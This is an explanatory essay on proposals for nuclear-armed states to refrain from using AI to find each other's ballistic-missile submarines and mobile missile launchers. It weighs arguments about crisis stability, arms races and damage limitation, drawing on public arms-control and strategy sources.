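# Restraint on using AI to locate ballistic-missile submarines and mobile missile launchers

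## How hidden nuclear forces deter, and where AI enters the search

Ballistic-missile submarines and mobile missile launchers are the nuclear forces that states protect mainly by hiding them. A ballistic-missile submarine (SSBN) is a nuclear-powered vessel that carries long-range nuclear missiles and can stay submerged for months. A mobile launcher is a large vehicle that carries and fires a ballistic missile. An enemy that does not know where these weapons are cannot destroy them, so some would survive even a massive surprise attack and could fire back.

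Artificial intelligence may make ballistic-missile submarines and mobile missile launchers easier to find. Some analysts therefore propose that nuclear-armed states pledge, jointly or individually, not to use AI to find them. Some critics want to keep the ability to find an enemy's missiles, because destroying even part of an arsenal could save lives in a war. Others expect the submarines and launchers to stay hidden whether or not states make such a pledge.

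### Second strike, counterforce and crisis stability

Nuclear deterrence works when a government holds back from attacking because it expects ruinous retaliation. The threat to retaliate deters little if the attack would destroy the weapons needed to carry it out. Strategists call a state's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack a second-strike capability. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that a first strike by either of two nuclear powers would be suicidal as long as each could inflict unacceptable damage in reply.

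When both sides have such a capability and both know it, the result is mutual assured destruction. *A Stable Nuclear Future* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) suggests that the relative peace between nuclear-armed states in the twentieth century depended partly on this condition. It cites the economist Thomas Schelling, who wrote in 1960 that a balance is stable only if neither side could attack first and remove the other's power to hit back.

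Counterforce means attacking an enemy's nuclear weapons rather than its cities. The attacker doesn't need to use nuclear weapons, or even have any. South Korea has none, but an essay from the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US military academy at West Point, describes it as quietly following a conventional counterforce strategy against North Korea.

A counterforce attack can aim either to disarm the enemy or to limit damage. A disarming strike, which Lalwani also calls a "splendid first strike", is meant to leave the enemy unable to retaliate in any serious way. Damage limitation has the more modest aim of destroying as many enemy weapons as possible to reduce the harm of a nuclear war, even if some survive. Russia's submarines illustrate the difference. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026*, estimate that Russia has about 704 warheads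 deployed on submarine missiles and assume that 11 boats carry them, an average of 64 each. If an enemy sank ten of the boats, it would limit damage by removing about 640 warheads from the war, but it would fail to disarm Russia because the last boat could still destroy dozens of cities.

A state could also try to block retaliation by disabling the networks that carry launch orders or by shooting down missiles in flight. A pledge not to search for hidden forces would not restrict either method.

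Crisis stability means that neither side in a crisis gains by striking first or fears losing its forces by waiting. Missiles in silos weaken it, because a silo cannot move and satellites can photograph it. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter of the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, explains that one missile with several warheads can destroy the missiles in as many as ten silos, so leaders may feel pressed to fire theirs early in a crisis before they lose them. Russia and the United States have long given this as their reason for keeping missiles on high alert. Hidden forces ease the pressure, since a government that trusts them to survive can wait. If that government came to believe that an enemy had found them, the pressure would return, even if the belief was mistaken.

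### Which states rely on hidden forces

Nine states held about 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026, by Kristensen and Korda's estimate, and they hide them in different ways.

Britain puts all its nuclear weapons on submarines. It has four and keeps at least one on patrol at all times, so on an ordinary day its second strike may depend on a single submarine. France divides about 290 warheads between submarines and aircraft, according to *French nuclear weapons, 2025* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025). Its four submarines take turns to keep up a continuous patrol. The warhead figure will soon be out of date, because President Emmanuel Macron ordered an increase on 2 March 2026. He also said that France would no longer publish the size of its arsenal, according to *France to Increase Nuclear Force and European Nuclear Cooperation* (Flatoff, 2026).

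The United States has 14 Ohio-class submarines, each with 20 missiles, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. Eight to ten of them are on patrol at any time, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Nuclear Modernization Programs*. The United States has no mobile launchers. Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace who joined Lalwani on the podcast, said the reason is political, because Americans would not accept nuclear missiles driving past their homes. A promise to leave mobile launchers alone would therefore restrict American searching without protecting any American weapon.

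Russia depends on hiding both submarines and mobile launchers. It operates 13 ballistic-missile submarines with 16 missiles each, and about two are usually in maintenance or overhaul. On land, the website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2026) lists 198 mobile intercontinental missiles and 112 in silos.

China's mobile launchers far outnumber its submarines. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) lists 104 launchers for two versions of the DF-31 missile and 28 for the DF-41, all able to reach the continental United States. It also lists about 300 launchers for the shorter-range DF-26, of which perhaps a third have a nuclear role. Many of China's launchers can shelter in tunnels across mountainous areas. In *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) consider it impossible for even a large nuclear power to prevent all of them from being used to retaliate.

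China is weaker at sea. It has six Type 094 submarines, with 12 missiles each, and one estimate put the first of them at two orders of magnitude louder than the quietest American and Russian boats. Later versions are probably quieter. China is also building about 350 new silos, which give an attacker more targets but do not conceal the missiles. In peacetime, China stores nearly all its warheads apart from their launchers. Kristensen and colleagues argue that this would not prevent retaliation, because an attack would probably follow a period of rising tension, leaving time to fit the warheads. They also argue that China does not need to keep its missiles on alert in peacetime because its launchers are spread among mountain tunnels.

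The other relevant states have smaller forces. India has about 190 warheads and may have begun to put a few of them on one submarine that makes occasional patrols. Pakistan has about 170 and is still developing and testing its sea-based weapons. North Korea has probably assembled around 60 warheads. It continues to field new short- and medium-range missile launchers and develop intercontinental missiles.

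### From detection to strike

Horowitz and colleagues attribute the weakness of counterforce largely to the difficulty of finding a submarine or mobile missile and following it long enough for a weapon to reach it. This requires a chain of tasks, and the target survives if any of them fails. AI could help much more with some of these tasks than with others.

The searcher must first detect a signal that stands out from its surroundings, such as a faint sound in a noisy sea or an odd shape under trees. Winter-Levy's account of how AI could help begins at this step, where machine learning could filter out noise and pick up signatures that human analysts would miss. The problem is false alarms. Suppose a navy divides an ocean into a million cells and its detector wrongly flags one cell in ten thousand. The navy would have to sort through a hundred false contacts alongside perhaps ten real submarines.

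So the searcher must identify each contact. At sea it may be a whale, a merchant ship or an attack submarine, which hunts ships and other submarines and carries no long-range nuclear ballistic missiles. On land it may be an ordinary lorry. Image-recognition software can sort pictures far faster than people, but some differences are not visible in a picture. The DF-26 launcher may carry a nuclear or a conventional missile. China's newest launcher, the DF-61, looks identical to the DF-41, and Kristensen and colleagues could not tell which one a satellite had photographed at a Chinese base in March 2026.

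Decoys also make the search harder. Both armies in Ukraine have used large numbers of them to imitate the look, radar return and heat of real equipment. According to the Modern War Institute's essay, AI is likely to improve deception too, for instance through underwater drones that adjust their signatures to pass for a ballistic-missile submarine.

Next, the searcher needs a location exact enough to aim at. Knowing only that a submarine is somewhere in the Barents Sea is of little use to a torpedo crew. A single sensor often gives only a direction or an outdated position. Data fusion addresses this by combining reports from many sensors and sources into one estimate of where the target is. For submarines, Winter-Levy lists sonar, instruments that detect how a steel hull disturbs the local magnetic field, and satellite radar that might pick out faint wakes on the surface. An analyst could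 add intercepted signals and reports from spies. Weighing thousands of such inputs at once is the clearest use for AI in the whole chain, though Winter-Levy warns that the task is much harder than it sounds.

The searcher must then keep track of the target, because it moves. Crews hide mobile launchers under netting and bridges and in tunnels. A truck that drives unseen for half an hour at 40 kilometres an hour could be anywhere in a circle of about 1,250 square kilometres. AI could shrink that area by predicting likely routes from past movements, and could steer satellites and drones towards where a lost target is most likely to reappear. The other side can also interfere with tracking. Russia has deployed lasers with at least five of its mobile missile divisions to cover their movements, and Kristensen and colleagues think one purpose may be to blind spy satellites.

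Someone must also pass the position to a weapon. Analysts check it, a commander approves the attack, and a crew enters the coordinates. This is harder under water, where reliable real-time communication with a submarine or drone is difficult. Software could save minutes by preparing target data and matching weapons to targets, but it could not make the decision easier to trust. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe a report that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty.

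Last, the weapon has to arrive before the target moves or fires. AI helps least here, because better software does not make a missile fly faster. The missiles on Russian submarines can launch within minutes. Kristensen and colleagues describe a Chinese exercise in November 2021 in which a missile battalion learned that an enemy strike would "kill" it in five minutes. The standard procedure was to evacuate, but the commander ordered his troops to launch on the spot. It is unclear from the report of the exercise whether the unit had a nuclear or a conventional role, but in either case a crew that thinks the enemy has found it has a motive to fire early.

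AI might also change the search indirectly, by speeding up research into new kinds of sensor. The Modern War Institute's essay mentions detectors for minute temperature disturbances under the sea and for the vortices left by a moving submarine. Winter-Levy accepts that AI could invent methods nobody has thought of, but sets the possibility aside as very hard to reason about. It could matter more than any improvement in existing methods, but nobody can sensibly estimate it.

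These arguments are about what AI could do, and none describes a system already in service. Horowitz and colleagues write that machine learning could improve the search "in principle", and that a disarming strike needs real-time information. States keep their actual abilities secret, so outsiders are reasoning from physics and what they know of the software.

### Four things a state could forgo

A government could limit its use of AI in the search at any of four points. The distinction matters because promises that sound alike can require very different sacrifices.

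A state could choose not to develop or buy the satellites, underwater microphones, magnetic detectors and drones that might find hidden forces, and not to use AI to design better ones. It would give up a lot by doing so, because militaries also use this equipment for anti-submarine warfare in general (finding, tracking and, in war, sinking submarines of any kind), and armies use the same satellites to watch conventional forces.

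A state could build sensors but forgo placing them where they would threaten another state's second strike, such as on the seabed outside a submarine base or in a strait that submarines must pass through. This would be a real concession, because submarines are easier to track in such places. Winter-Levy recalls that the US Navy was at times good at tracking Soviet submarines between the 1960s and the 1980s, partly because they had to pass through narrow waters such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom. Chinese analysts have discussed using large shoals of underwater drones to follow American ballistic-missile submarines through chokepoints. This kind of restraint would also cover the software that steers such drones.

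A state could keep collecting data for other purposes but forgo fusing them to find submarines or mobile launchers. Satellites would still photograph Chinese roads, but nobody would train or run a model to pick out DF-41 launchers and estimate where they had gone. Most of what AI adds to the search comes at this stage, including cleaning signals, recognizing objects and predicting movements. The limit would apply to programs and the tasks people give them, and would leave the hardware unchanged.

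Or it could leave the result out of its strike plans, assigning no weapons to the submarines and launchers and rehearsing no attack, even if it knew roughly where they were. Even this would be a departure for the United States, whose targeting has typically aimed to hold an enemy's nuclear forces at risk along with other military targets. It would also be the easiest of the four to reverse, because the sensors, data and models would all still be in place.

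Diplomats and analysts who write about restraint sometimes speak of a sanctuary declaration, a statement that a state will not target, or will not try to locate, another state's second-strike forces. A promise not to target them changes only strike plans, while a promise not to locate them would also rule out fusing data to search for them and, depending on its wording, could limit where a navy puts its sensors.

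## The case for a pledge not to hunt second-strike forces with AI

Rose Gottemoeller led the American team that negotiated New START, the last treaty to cap American and Russian strategic weapons, which expired in February 2026. In *The Standstill Conundrum* (2021), she argues that nuclear-armed states should consider a sanctuary declaration because they may lose the ability to hide their weapons. She expects the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France to lose it at about the same time, between 2041 and 2046.

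She is more confident about tracking launchers on land than submarines at sea. Commercial satellites can already photograph the same spot several times a day, infrared and other sensors can detect objects through darkness and cloud, and AI can help analysts sort the pictures. She expects real-time tracking of launchers eventually, though not immediately. She had long doubted that anyone could make the oceans transparent, but progress in quantum sensing, which uses the behaviour of atoms and particles to measure very faint signals, led her to ask whether it might happen by the 2040s. She gives no calculation for that date, which depends on her assumption that the major powers will keep pace with one another in sensors and AI, so that no power's submarines stay hidden for much longer than the others'.

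If Gottemoeller is right, submarines and mobile launchers would come under the same use-or-lose pressure as missiles in silos, and their owners would keep them on high alert. She accepts that equal exposure might be stabilizing in one sense, because building more missiles would only give a government's enemies more targets. She also warns of risky years before exposure is equal, when some states may be ahead of others.

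She doubts that a disarming strike would work even then. An attacker would have to follow and hit many moving launchers at once, which she considers extremely hard and perhaps impossible, and the defender could use the same technologies for decoys and jamming. But American planners have prepared against a disarming strike for almost 70 years without knowing how real the danger was. Her case for restraint therefore requires only that governments will prepare as if someone could carry out such a strike.

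Gottemoeller suggests negotiating a sanctuary, in which nuclear-armed states agree not to target one another's second-strike forces. She also suggests making those forces more predictable through measures such as exchanges of information, secure lines between leaders and frank talks about how to protect the forces. She would also reconsider limits on technologies and weapons. Limits that states could verify would make the sanctuary more credible, though she admits that the history of technology control is not encouraging.

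Her sanctuary covers only targeting, so a state could honour it and still track every submarine. She also raises the possibility of extending the traditional ban on interfering with national technical means (the satellites and other remote sensors that states use to check arms agreements) to newer sensors. That could protect some of the satellites that may expose Russian and Chinese launchers. She expects all governments to acquire the ability to find these forces and asks them to limit how they use it. She also insists that the United States must not fall behind in advanced technology.

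### How fear of being found could lead to war

The argument for restraint is that if a government fears its submarines and mobile launchers will be found, it will build more weapons, keep them readier to fire, give crews more freedom to launch and, in a crisis, fire sooner. These steps would also endanger the state doing the searching. The evidence is stronger for some of them than for others.

*Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) documents fears in several countries that new technology could expose second-strike forces. Researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing wrote in 2018 that China and Russia increasingly worried about technology for tracking mobile launchers. A committee of Britain's House of Lords acknowledged in 2023 that AI could threaten second-strike forces. In 2024 a report from Lawrence Livermore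 National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, argued for American mobile missiles because AI and new sensors might expose the country's submarines.

American submarines are very hard to find. Stefanick (2025) judges that searching for them would be enormously expensive and highly uncertain to succeed. If some American analysts worry anyway, a danger clearly doesn't have to be proven to cause fear.

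AI may also make such fears harder to settle. A government can count a rival's ships and satellites, but it can't see how much a software update has improved the rival's sonar. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, warns in *AI and International Stability* (2021) that military abilities could become harder to judge as they shift into software, raising the risk of miscalculation. It adds that AI might instead improve intelligence enough to make military power easier to assess. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a paper on the dangers of hurrying AI development, is more pessimistic, arguing that every nuclear power must assume a higher risk of losing its weapons.

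A government that doubts its second strike might adopt launch on warning, which means firing its missiles after sensors report an incoming attack but before it lands. Su and colleagues expect some states to do this. It saves the weapons from destruction without hiding them, but a false alarm could start a war. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system wrongly reported an American missile attack. States can also have reasons for this policy other than fear of discovery. The United States keeps the option of launching its silo missiles on warning even though its submarines are well hidden.

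Delegated launch authority is mainly a problem at sea. Tong Zhao, a specialist in Chinese nuclear policy, argues in the Carnegie Endowment's *Tides of Change* (2018) that Beijing may have to choose between tight control of its submarines and letting crews launch on their own authority in some circumstances. Delegation would raise the risk of an accidental or unauthorized launch. But the pressure to delegate comes largely from doubts about communication with the submarines, and a pledge not to search for them would not fix communication failures.

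Zhao therefore also asks the United States to consider not interfering with the systems that carry orders to Chinese submarines. He cites reports that American aircraft once disrupted communications with a Chinese nuclear submarine, probably an attack submarine, during an exercise in the Yellow Sea, and that China sent fighter jets in response. Gottemoeller notes that launcher crews on land are easier to reach. There is therefore less reason to delegate authority to them.

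Early nuclear use is the most dangerous step and the least certain. Zhao worries about a conventional war in which American forces hunt China's attack submarines and Beijing mistakes this for a hunt for its ballistic-missile submarines. Beijing might then feel pressure to reconsider its promise never to use nuclear weapons first. But firing first at the United States would invite the destruction that China's nuclear weapons are meant to deter. To fire first, Chinese leaders would have to believe that a nuclear attack on them was almost certain anyway.

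Experts disagree about whether new technology makes a first strike more tempting. Gottemoeller cites a 2021 literature review by Brad Roberts and colleagues at Livermore, in which some experts expected new technologies to make striking first look more valuable, while others expected leaders to be less confident that it would succeed. Because a nuclear war would be so destructive, the case for a pledge holds even if early use is unlikely, as long as the pledge makes early use less likely.

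### Whether fear explains China's build-up

China is the best test of the claim that fear produces larger arsenals, because it relies heavily on hidden launchers and has expanded its forces quickly. Bin Li and Riqiang Wu of Tsinghua University argue in *U.S. strategy of damage limitation vis-à-vis China* (2024) that China's modernization is partly a response to American programmes. They discuss missile defence, anti-submarine warfare and plans for radar satellites that could follow moving vehicles through cloud.

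Li and Wu put the American stockpile at 5,244 warheads and the Chinese one at 500. They write that the gap is so wide that changing either arsenal by half would make little difference to the survival of China's weapons. Whether the United States knows where those weapons are matters more.

Knowing where China's forces are would also help American missile defences. If defenders fire four interceptors at each incoming warhead, 64 interceptors can engage only 16 warheads. That is a small fraction of 500 Chinese warheads, but it could be most of those left after a first strike on forces the United States had located. A limit on searching could therefore be worth more to Beijing than a cut in American warheads.

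China's new silos are harder to explain this way, since one would expect a state that feared discovery to invest in better hiding. The silos would make sense if China had stopped trusting concealment and planned to launch on warning, and Su and colleagues report that the United States has cited them as evidence of such a plan. But they would make equal sense if China wanted to match American and Russian forces, and Gottemoeller mentions experts who suspect such a "sprint to parity."

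China may have other motives for its submarine programme. Zhao could not tell in 2018 whether the programme had a clear strategic goal or resulted from available money and bureaucratic interests.

Even if fear drove the build-up, AI was probably not the main cause. China began to feel pressure from American missile defence in the late 1990s, and the United States had not yet deployed the radar satellites when Li and Wu wrote. Missile defence may also matter more than searching. Wu (2015) proposed that China explicitly link its arsenal to American missile defences, building more missiles if those defences improved. A pledge not to use AI for searching would not address that motive.

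A threatened state can also respond without making anyone less safe. *Raising the minimum*, a study of the Chinese build-up by the think tank Defense Priorities, observes that all nuclear states have moved to make their forces more survivable. Quieter submarines do this without adding warheads. Wu (2011), in *Survivability of China's Sea-Based Nuclear Forces*, concluded that China urgently needed to make the Type 094 submarine quieter because it was vulnerable even in shallow water.

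The Chinese case better supports the claim that even a mistaken fear can shape policy. In a companion chapter from the Carnegie Endowment (2018), Zhao writes that concerns about the survival of China's land-based missiles may be overstated, but that Chinese policymakers widely share them.

### Who would promise what

Zhao has made the most specific proposal. He wants the United States to commit not to conduct strategic anti-submarine warfare (operations against ballistic-missile submarines) against China. Political leaders would make the decision and give the military clear orders, because he expects officers to put too much weight on tactical advantage. Ideally, Washington would declare publicly that its military "does not and will not" hunt these submarines. If that proved impossible, officials could give the same assurance in private.

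The United States would make this commitment alone. Zhao expects it to give China less reason to delegate launch authority, keep as many submarines as possible at sea or guard them aggressively. He also asks Beijing to declare that its submarines are only for retaliation, explain how it decides how many it needs and settle for a small fleet. These would be separate steps rather than the terms of a treaty, because he thinks distrust and the secrecy around submarines make a formal, verifiable agreement unrealistic.

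He anticipated part of the problem before the recent advances in AI. He suggests that once navies have armed underwater drones, they could promise restraint in using them to threaten ballistic-missile submarines.

One obstacle is that such a pledge would come close to admitting mutual vulnerability, the condition in which neither country can escape the other's retaliation. Chinese experts want Washington to acknowledge this condition openly. American governments have hesitated, partly because allies such as Japan rely on an American threat to use nuclear weapons on their behalf and might trust that threat less if Washington conceded that China could always strike American cities in reply.

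As a fallback, Zhao proposes that the United States say publicly that China's submarines contribute to strategic stability, as it has long said of its own. This would not stop an American submarine from trailing a Chinese one. A full acknowledgement of mutual vulnerability would not stop it either, because it describes a condition and does not restrict any activity.

Li and Wu call only for a nuclear dialogue that takes account of the differences between the two arsenals, and they do not draft a pledge. Wu's 2015 idea about missile defence could in principle extend to searching for second-strike forces, although he did not propose this. China could then make a concrete offer to hold down its missile numbers for as long as the United States refrained from hunting the missiles.

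More recent proposals discuss AI surveillance but stop short of asking states to give it up. Su and colleagues suggest that states could renounce or limit AI in certain weapon systems, or agree on rules for provocative activities, as Moscow and Washington did in 1972 for incidents at sea. Their examples of such activities include an Australian, British and American test of AI on sonar data to track Chinese submarines, and a Chinese radar satellite, thought to carry AI processors, that imaged the US Navy base at Norfolk, Virginia.

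Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, warns in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) that using AI to detect and continuously monitor other states' nuclear forces could push those states to strike first in a crisis or to build more weapons. But his proposed remedies do not include a ban on such monitoring. The closest is a rule that AI should not select targets for nuclear war plans, which would still let human planners use whatever AI had found.

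The Rome Declaration, which a meeting of Nobel laureates and other experts adopted in July 2026, has a similar gap. According to the European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026), it calls for a treaty against the reckless use of AI in nuclear command, control and launch systems. Its other demands include longer decision times and meaningful human control.

Under a mutual pledge, the United States would give up more than China or Russia, at least at first. Stefanick notes that Russian and Chinese submarines are easier to detect than American ones and sail from ports close to US allies. Washington already has part of the ability to hunt second-strike forces, which Beijing mostly lacks. The United States would benefit indirectly, because its rivals would be less likely to fire early or to keep building weapons. The exchange could look more even later, since Gottemoeller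 expects the American lead in satellite sensing to be short-lived. Britain, whose nuclear weapons are all on submarines, would gain from any pledge that Russia kept.

Rivals have chosen to stay vulnerable before. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) recalls that the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 1972 because advanced missile defences could have upset the balance that deterred a first strike. But the treaty limited radars and interceptors, which are easier to observe than software, and the United States withdrew from it in 2002. Cold War scholars also proposed sanctuaries for submarines, but neither superpower endorsed them.

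### Three possible wordings

A pledge could restrict attack plans, tracking or the use of AI. The wordings below are illustrations and do not come from any government. In each, "hidden nuclear forces" means ballistic-missile submarines and nuclear-armed mobile launchers.

| Pledge | Possible wording | What it permits | What it forbids |
|---|---|---|---|
| No targeting | "We will not plan, rehearse or carry out attacks on another state's hidden nuclear forces." | Finding and following them by any means, including AI | Assigning weapons to them; exercises that simulate attacks on them |
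| No peacetime tracking | "Unless we are at war with a state, we will not follow its hidden nuclear forces or try to keep a current record of where they are." | General surveillance of seas and roads; chance detections; tracking once a war begins | Trailing submarines from port; steering satellites or drones to keep a launcher in view |
| No AI fusion | "We will not build, train or use AI systems to combine data in order to locate another state's hidden nuclear forces." | Analysis by people; collecting data for other purposes; using AI to find other targets | Software that merges sonar, radar and intercepted signals to locate these submarines; similar systems for launchers |

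The no-targeting pledge is closest to Gottemoeller's sanctuary. It would restrict intelligence services the least, but it would also offer the least reassurance, because each state would know that its rival might still be tracking its forces. The drafters would have to decide whether the pledge lapsed once the other state had fired a nuclear weapon. Without that exception, a government under attack would be bound not to strike its attacker's remaining missiles.

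A ban on peacetime tracking deals more directly with the fear of discovery. It covers much of what Zhao wants, though he proposes no exception for war. Exempting wartime would weaken the pledge, because he expects threats to China's submarines to be most dangerous during a conventional war. Removing the exception would restrict the US Navy more, since it would have to leave those submarines alone while fighting the fleet around them.

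A ban on AI fusion would address the newest source of fear but leave older methods in place. An American attack submarine could still wait outside a Chinese port and follow a missile submarine to sea. The drafters would need to define AI, since navies have long used computers to process sonar signals, and to say when a model for finding submarines in general becomes a model for finding missile submarines. Outsiders would struggle to check compliance on either point.

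Any of these pledges would also have to deal with launchers that can carry both nuclear and conventional missiles, such as China's DF-26. If the pledge covered them, the United States would have to stop looking for conventional missiles that could hit its bases and ships. Excluding them would leave part of China's nuclear force unprotected by the pledge.

### What governments have said about AI and nuclear weapons

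As of December 2026, no nuclear-armed state appears to have publicly promised not to use AI to find another state's submarines or mobile launchers. The existing public promises about AI and nuclear weapons concern human control over the weapons' use. States could have given private assurances of the kind Zhao suggested without outsiders knowing.

Kimball collects the main statements by nuclear-armed states on the human role in nuclear decisions. In 2022, Britain, France and the United States said they would keep human control and involvement in all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In a May 2026 report for a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, Russia said that human judgement plays a decisive role in its nuclear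 affairs. The United States said in its own report that it would keep a human "in the loop" in all cases.

A state could keep all of these promises while using AI to find all of an enemy's submarines, as long as a person ordered the attack. The word "informing" in the 2022 statement comes closest to covering the search, since the location of enemy forces would inform a president's decision. But the statement only requires people to be involved in that work and does not rule out the search.

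Promises of human control are also easier to make than a promise not to search for second-strike forces, which would require militaries to give up something they may want. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that Biden and Xi could easily agree on human control because neither would ever have considered letting AI decide on a launch.

Even the less demanding promise, to keep the use of nuclear weapons under human control, has met resistance. The United States dropped a sentence on human control from its 2023 declaration on military AI while seeking support from other countries. Su and colleagues explain that officials from states without nuclear weapons feared the sentence might make nuclear use seem legitimate if a human ordered it.

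In December 2025 the UN General Assembly urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies that keep AI in nuclear command systems under human control. The United States voted against that resolution, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The United States also opposed a broader resolution on military AI, which it said risked leading to "a global governance regime".

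The United States and China declined to join a declaration at a February 2026 summit on military AI in Spain, as Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026) reports. The United States also stayed away from a three-day UN meeting on military AI that year, according to the Arms Control Association (2026). In September, Kimball wrote in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) that nuclear-armed states had still not held sustained talks on how to put human control into practice.

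## The case for keeping the ability to find them

A pledge not to search for hidden nuclear forces would conflict with American war plans, which target enemy nuclear forces partly to limit the damage those forces could do. The latest public account of the guidance behind these plans is a Defense Department report from November 2024. The Federation of American Scientists expects that, unless the government says otherwise, many people will assume the United States must be able to limit damage from several adversaries at once.

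Elbridge Colby, the under secretary of defense for policy, is leading a review that may change the guidance. According to the Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026), NBC News reported in August 2026 that he wanted to give damage limitation less weight without necessarily dropping it, and the report alarmed some members of Congress who favour nuclear superiority. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon wants ‘expanding options’ for nuclear weapons, officials say* (2026) reports that Colby announced no change and said the Pentagon would not publish the result. Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment told Breaking Defense that the administration seemed to be postponing the problem of limiting damage from Russia and China at once. He did not expect it to give up the capability against either country.

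### Saving lives if deterrence fails

The simplest reason to refuse the pledge is that deterrence may fail. If it does, a government would still want fewer warheads to land on its cities. Matthew Kroenig, a political scientist at Georgetown University, makes this argument in Green, Long and colleagues (2017), an exchange of letters in the journal *International Security*. He thinks limiting damage matters at every level of destruction. He argues that any president would want to protect as much of the country as possible, and that anyone who disagrees would have to treat millions of American lives as politically irrelevant.

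Kroenig was answering Glaser and Fetter (2016), who conclude that the United States should not try to preserve a damage-limitation capability against China. They accept part of his reasoning. In their view, the prospect of losing even one city would deter almost any president from starting a war, but a president who already expects a massive attack must choose between striking first, which would make retaliation certain but smaller, and waiting, which might avoid war or bring the full attack. They cite a 1960s American document estimating that a first strike combined with missile defences could cut American deaths from 120 million to between 10 and 40 million. No sane leader would start a war on those terms, but the lower toll is plainly better.

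The argument for being able to find hidden forces gets stronger as silos become easier to destroy. In *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, the political scientist Daryl Press cites calculations he made with Keir Lieber, which found that two American warheads had about a 79 per cent chance of destroying a hardened Russian silo in 1985 and would have about a 96 per cent chance today. Greater accuracy also allows smaller explosions, since a warhead needs only one-eighth of the explosive power to destroy the same silo if the missile's typical miss distance halves. The warhead could also explode in the air instead of on the ground, with little or no fallout. With silos this vulnerable, submarines and mobile launchers would make up most of what survived an attack, and a state that had promised not to look for them would have given up much of its remaining chance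 to limit damage.

Press shares the fear of disarming strikes and arms races, so he does not present this as good news. He advises building varied forces, some mobile and some in hardened shelters.

The main reply to Kroenig is that a rival can build more weapons. Glaser and Fetter estimated in 2016 that China's 25 or so mobile intercontinental missiles would probably survive an American attack. If four in five worked, 20 would launch. Two interceptors per warhead, each with a 30 per cent chance of success, would stop about half, and ten would arrive. Ten warheads on the ten largest American cities would effectively end economic activity in places that produce more than a third of the country's output. Chinese decoys and attacks on American radars would let through most of the other ten.

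They expected China to have about 100 such missiles by 2030. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists counts 132 launchers for them already. If each carried one warhead, the United States would have to destroy about four-fifths of the launchers before they fired to get back to ten arriving warheads. This calculation leaves out China's new silos and its submarines.

Kroenig does not expect the United States to disarm China. He would accept that some Chinese weapons will always survive, but keep a larger American arsenal and whatever ability to limit damage remains. Glaser and Fetter reply that the people saved by limiting damage might face famine and disease in a ruined country, that the capability could cost hundreds of billions of dollars per decade, and that pursuing it would make war more likely.

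The better the capability works, the more extra risk of war would be worth accepting. Suppose a nuclear war would kill 100 million Americans, and finding some of the enemy's missiles would reduce that to 80 million. The capability saves lives on average only if it raises the probability of war by less than a quarter, because 1.25 times 80 million is 100 million. If it could reduce deaths to 20 million, the probability of war would have to become five times as high to cancel the gain. These figures are invented, and nobody can measure how much a better search raises the risk of war, but the example shows why a weak capability is hard to justify even for someone who cares only about saving lives.

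American strategists still disagree about whether the United States should target nuclear forces. An article in War on the Rocks argues that it should stop, because enough Russian and Chinese weapons would survive an attack to make it pointless. The article also quotes Franklin Miller, a former senior official, who wants the United States to threaten both countries' military forces, "separately and in combination".

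### Making promises to allies believable

The United States promises to use nuclear weapons to defend allies such as Japan, a policy strategists call extended deterrence. This promise is harder to believe than a threat to retaliate for an attack on the United States itself, because a president who kept it might lose American cities for Japan's sake. If the United States could limit that loss, China might take the promise more seriously and Japan might feel less need for nuclear weapons of its own.

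Brendan Green and Austin Long, who also wrote to the journal, see a crisis between nuclear powers as a contest in which the side more willing to risk catastrophe has the advantage. A damage-limitation capability could increase that willingness even if nobody was sure it would work. China would only have to believe that an American president would gamble on it in a desperate moment. A Heritage Foundation *Backgrounder* (2026) similarly argues that a rival is less likely to start a war if it thinks the United States might use shorter-range nuclear weapons.

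Kroenig also writes that no nuclear-armed state has ever made a military threat to force concessions from a state with nuclear superiority. This may be evidence that superiority deters such threats, but there have been few pairs of nuclear rivals, and the state with more warheads has often been stronger in other ways too.

Glaser and Fetter think the alliance benefit is small because American and Japanese conventional forces can already deny China a quick victory over Japan. They point out that during the Cold War the United States could not limit damage from a Soviet attack, yet it reassured Western Europe with troops stationed there, nuclear weapons on allied soil and plans for limited nuclear strikes. They make an exception for Taiwan, which is harder to defend, but argue that China cares more about Taiwan than the United States does and would accept greater risks. They concede that their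 view of Japan could change if China's conventional forces became much stronger and the allies did not keep up.

Green and Long answer that a conventional advantage may not be enough. China would be most likely to start a confrontation over something it considered vital, whatever the local balance of forces. The United States might then need a believable nuclear threat.

The capability could also tempt leaders to strike. As a crisis worsened, China would probably move its launchers out of their bases. Each launcher that left would make an American attack less effective, so American commanders would have a reason to attack soon. Knowing this, Chinese leaders would have a reason to move the launchers sooner or to let more officers fire them. Glaser and Fetter consider an early American attack extremely unlikely unless leaders already expected nuclear war, but a series of such steps could create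 that expectation.

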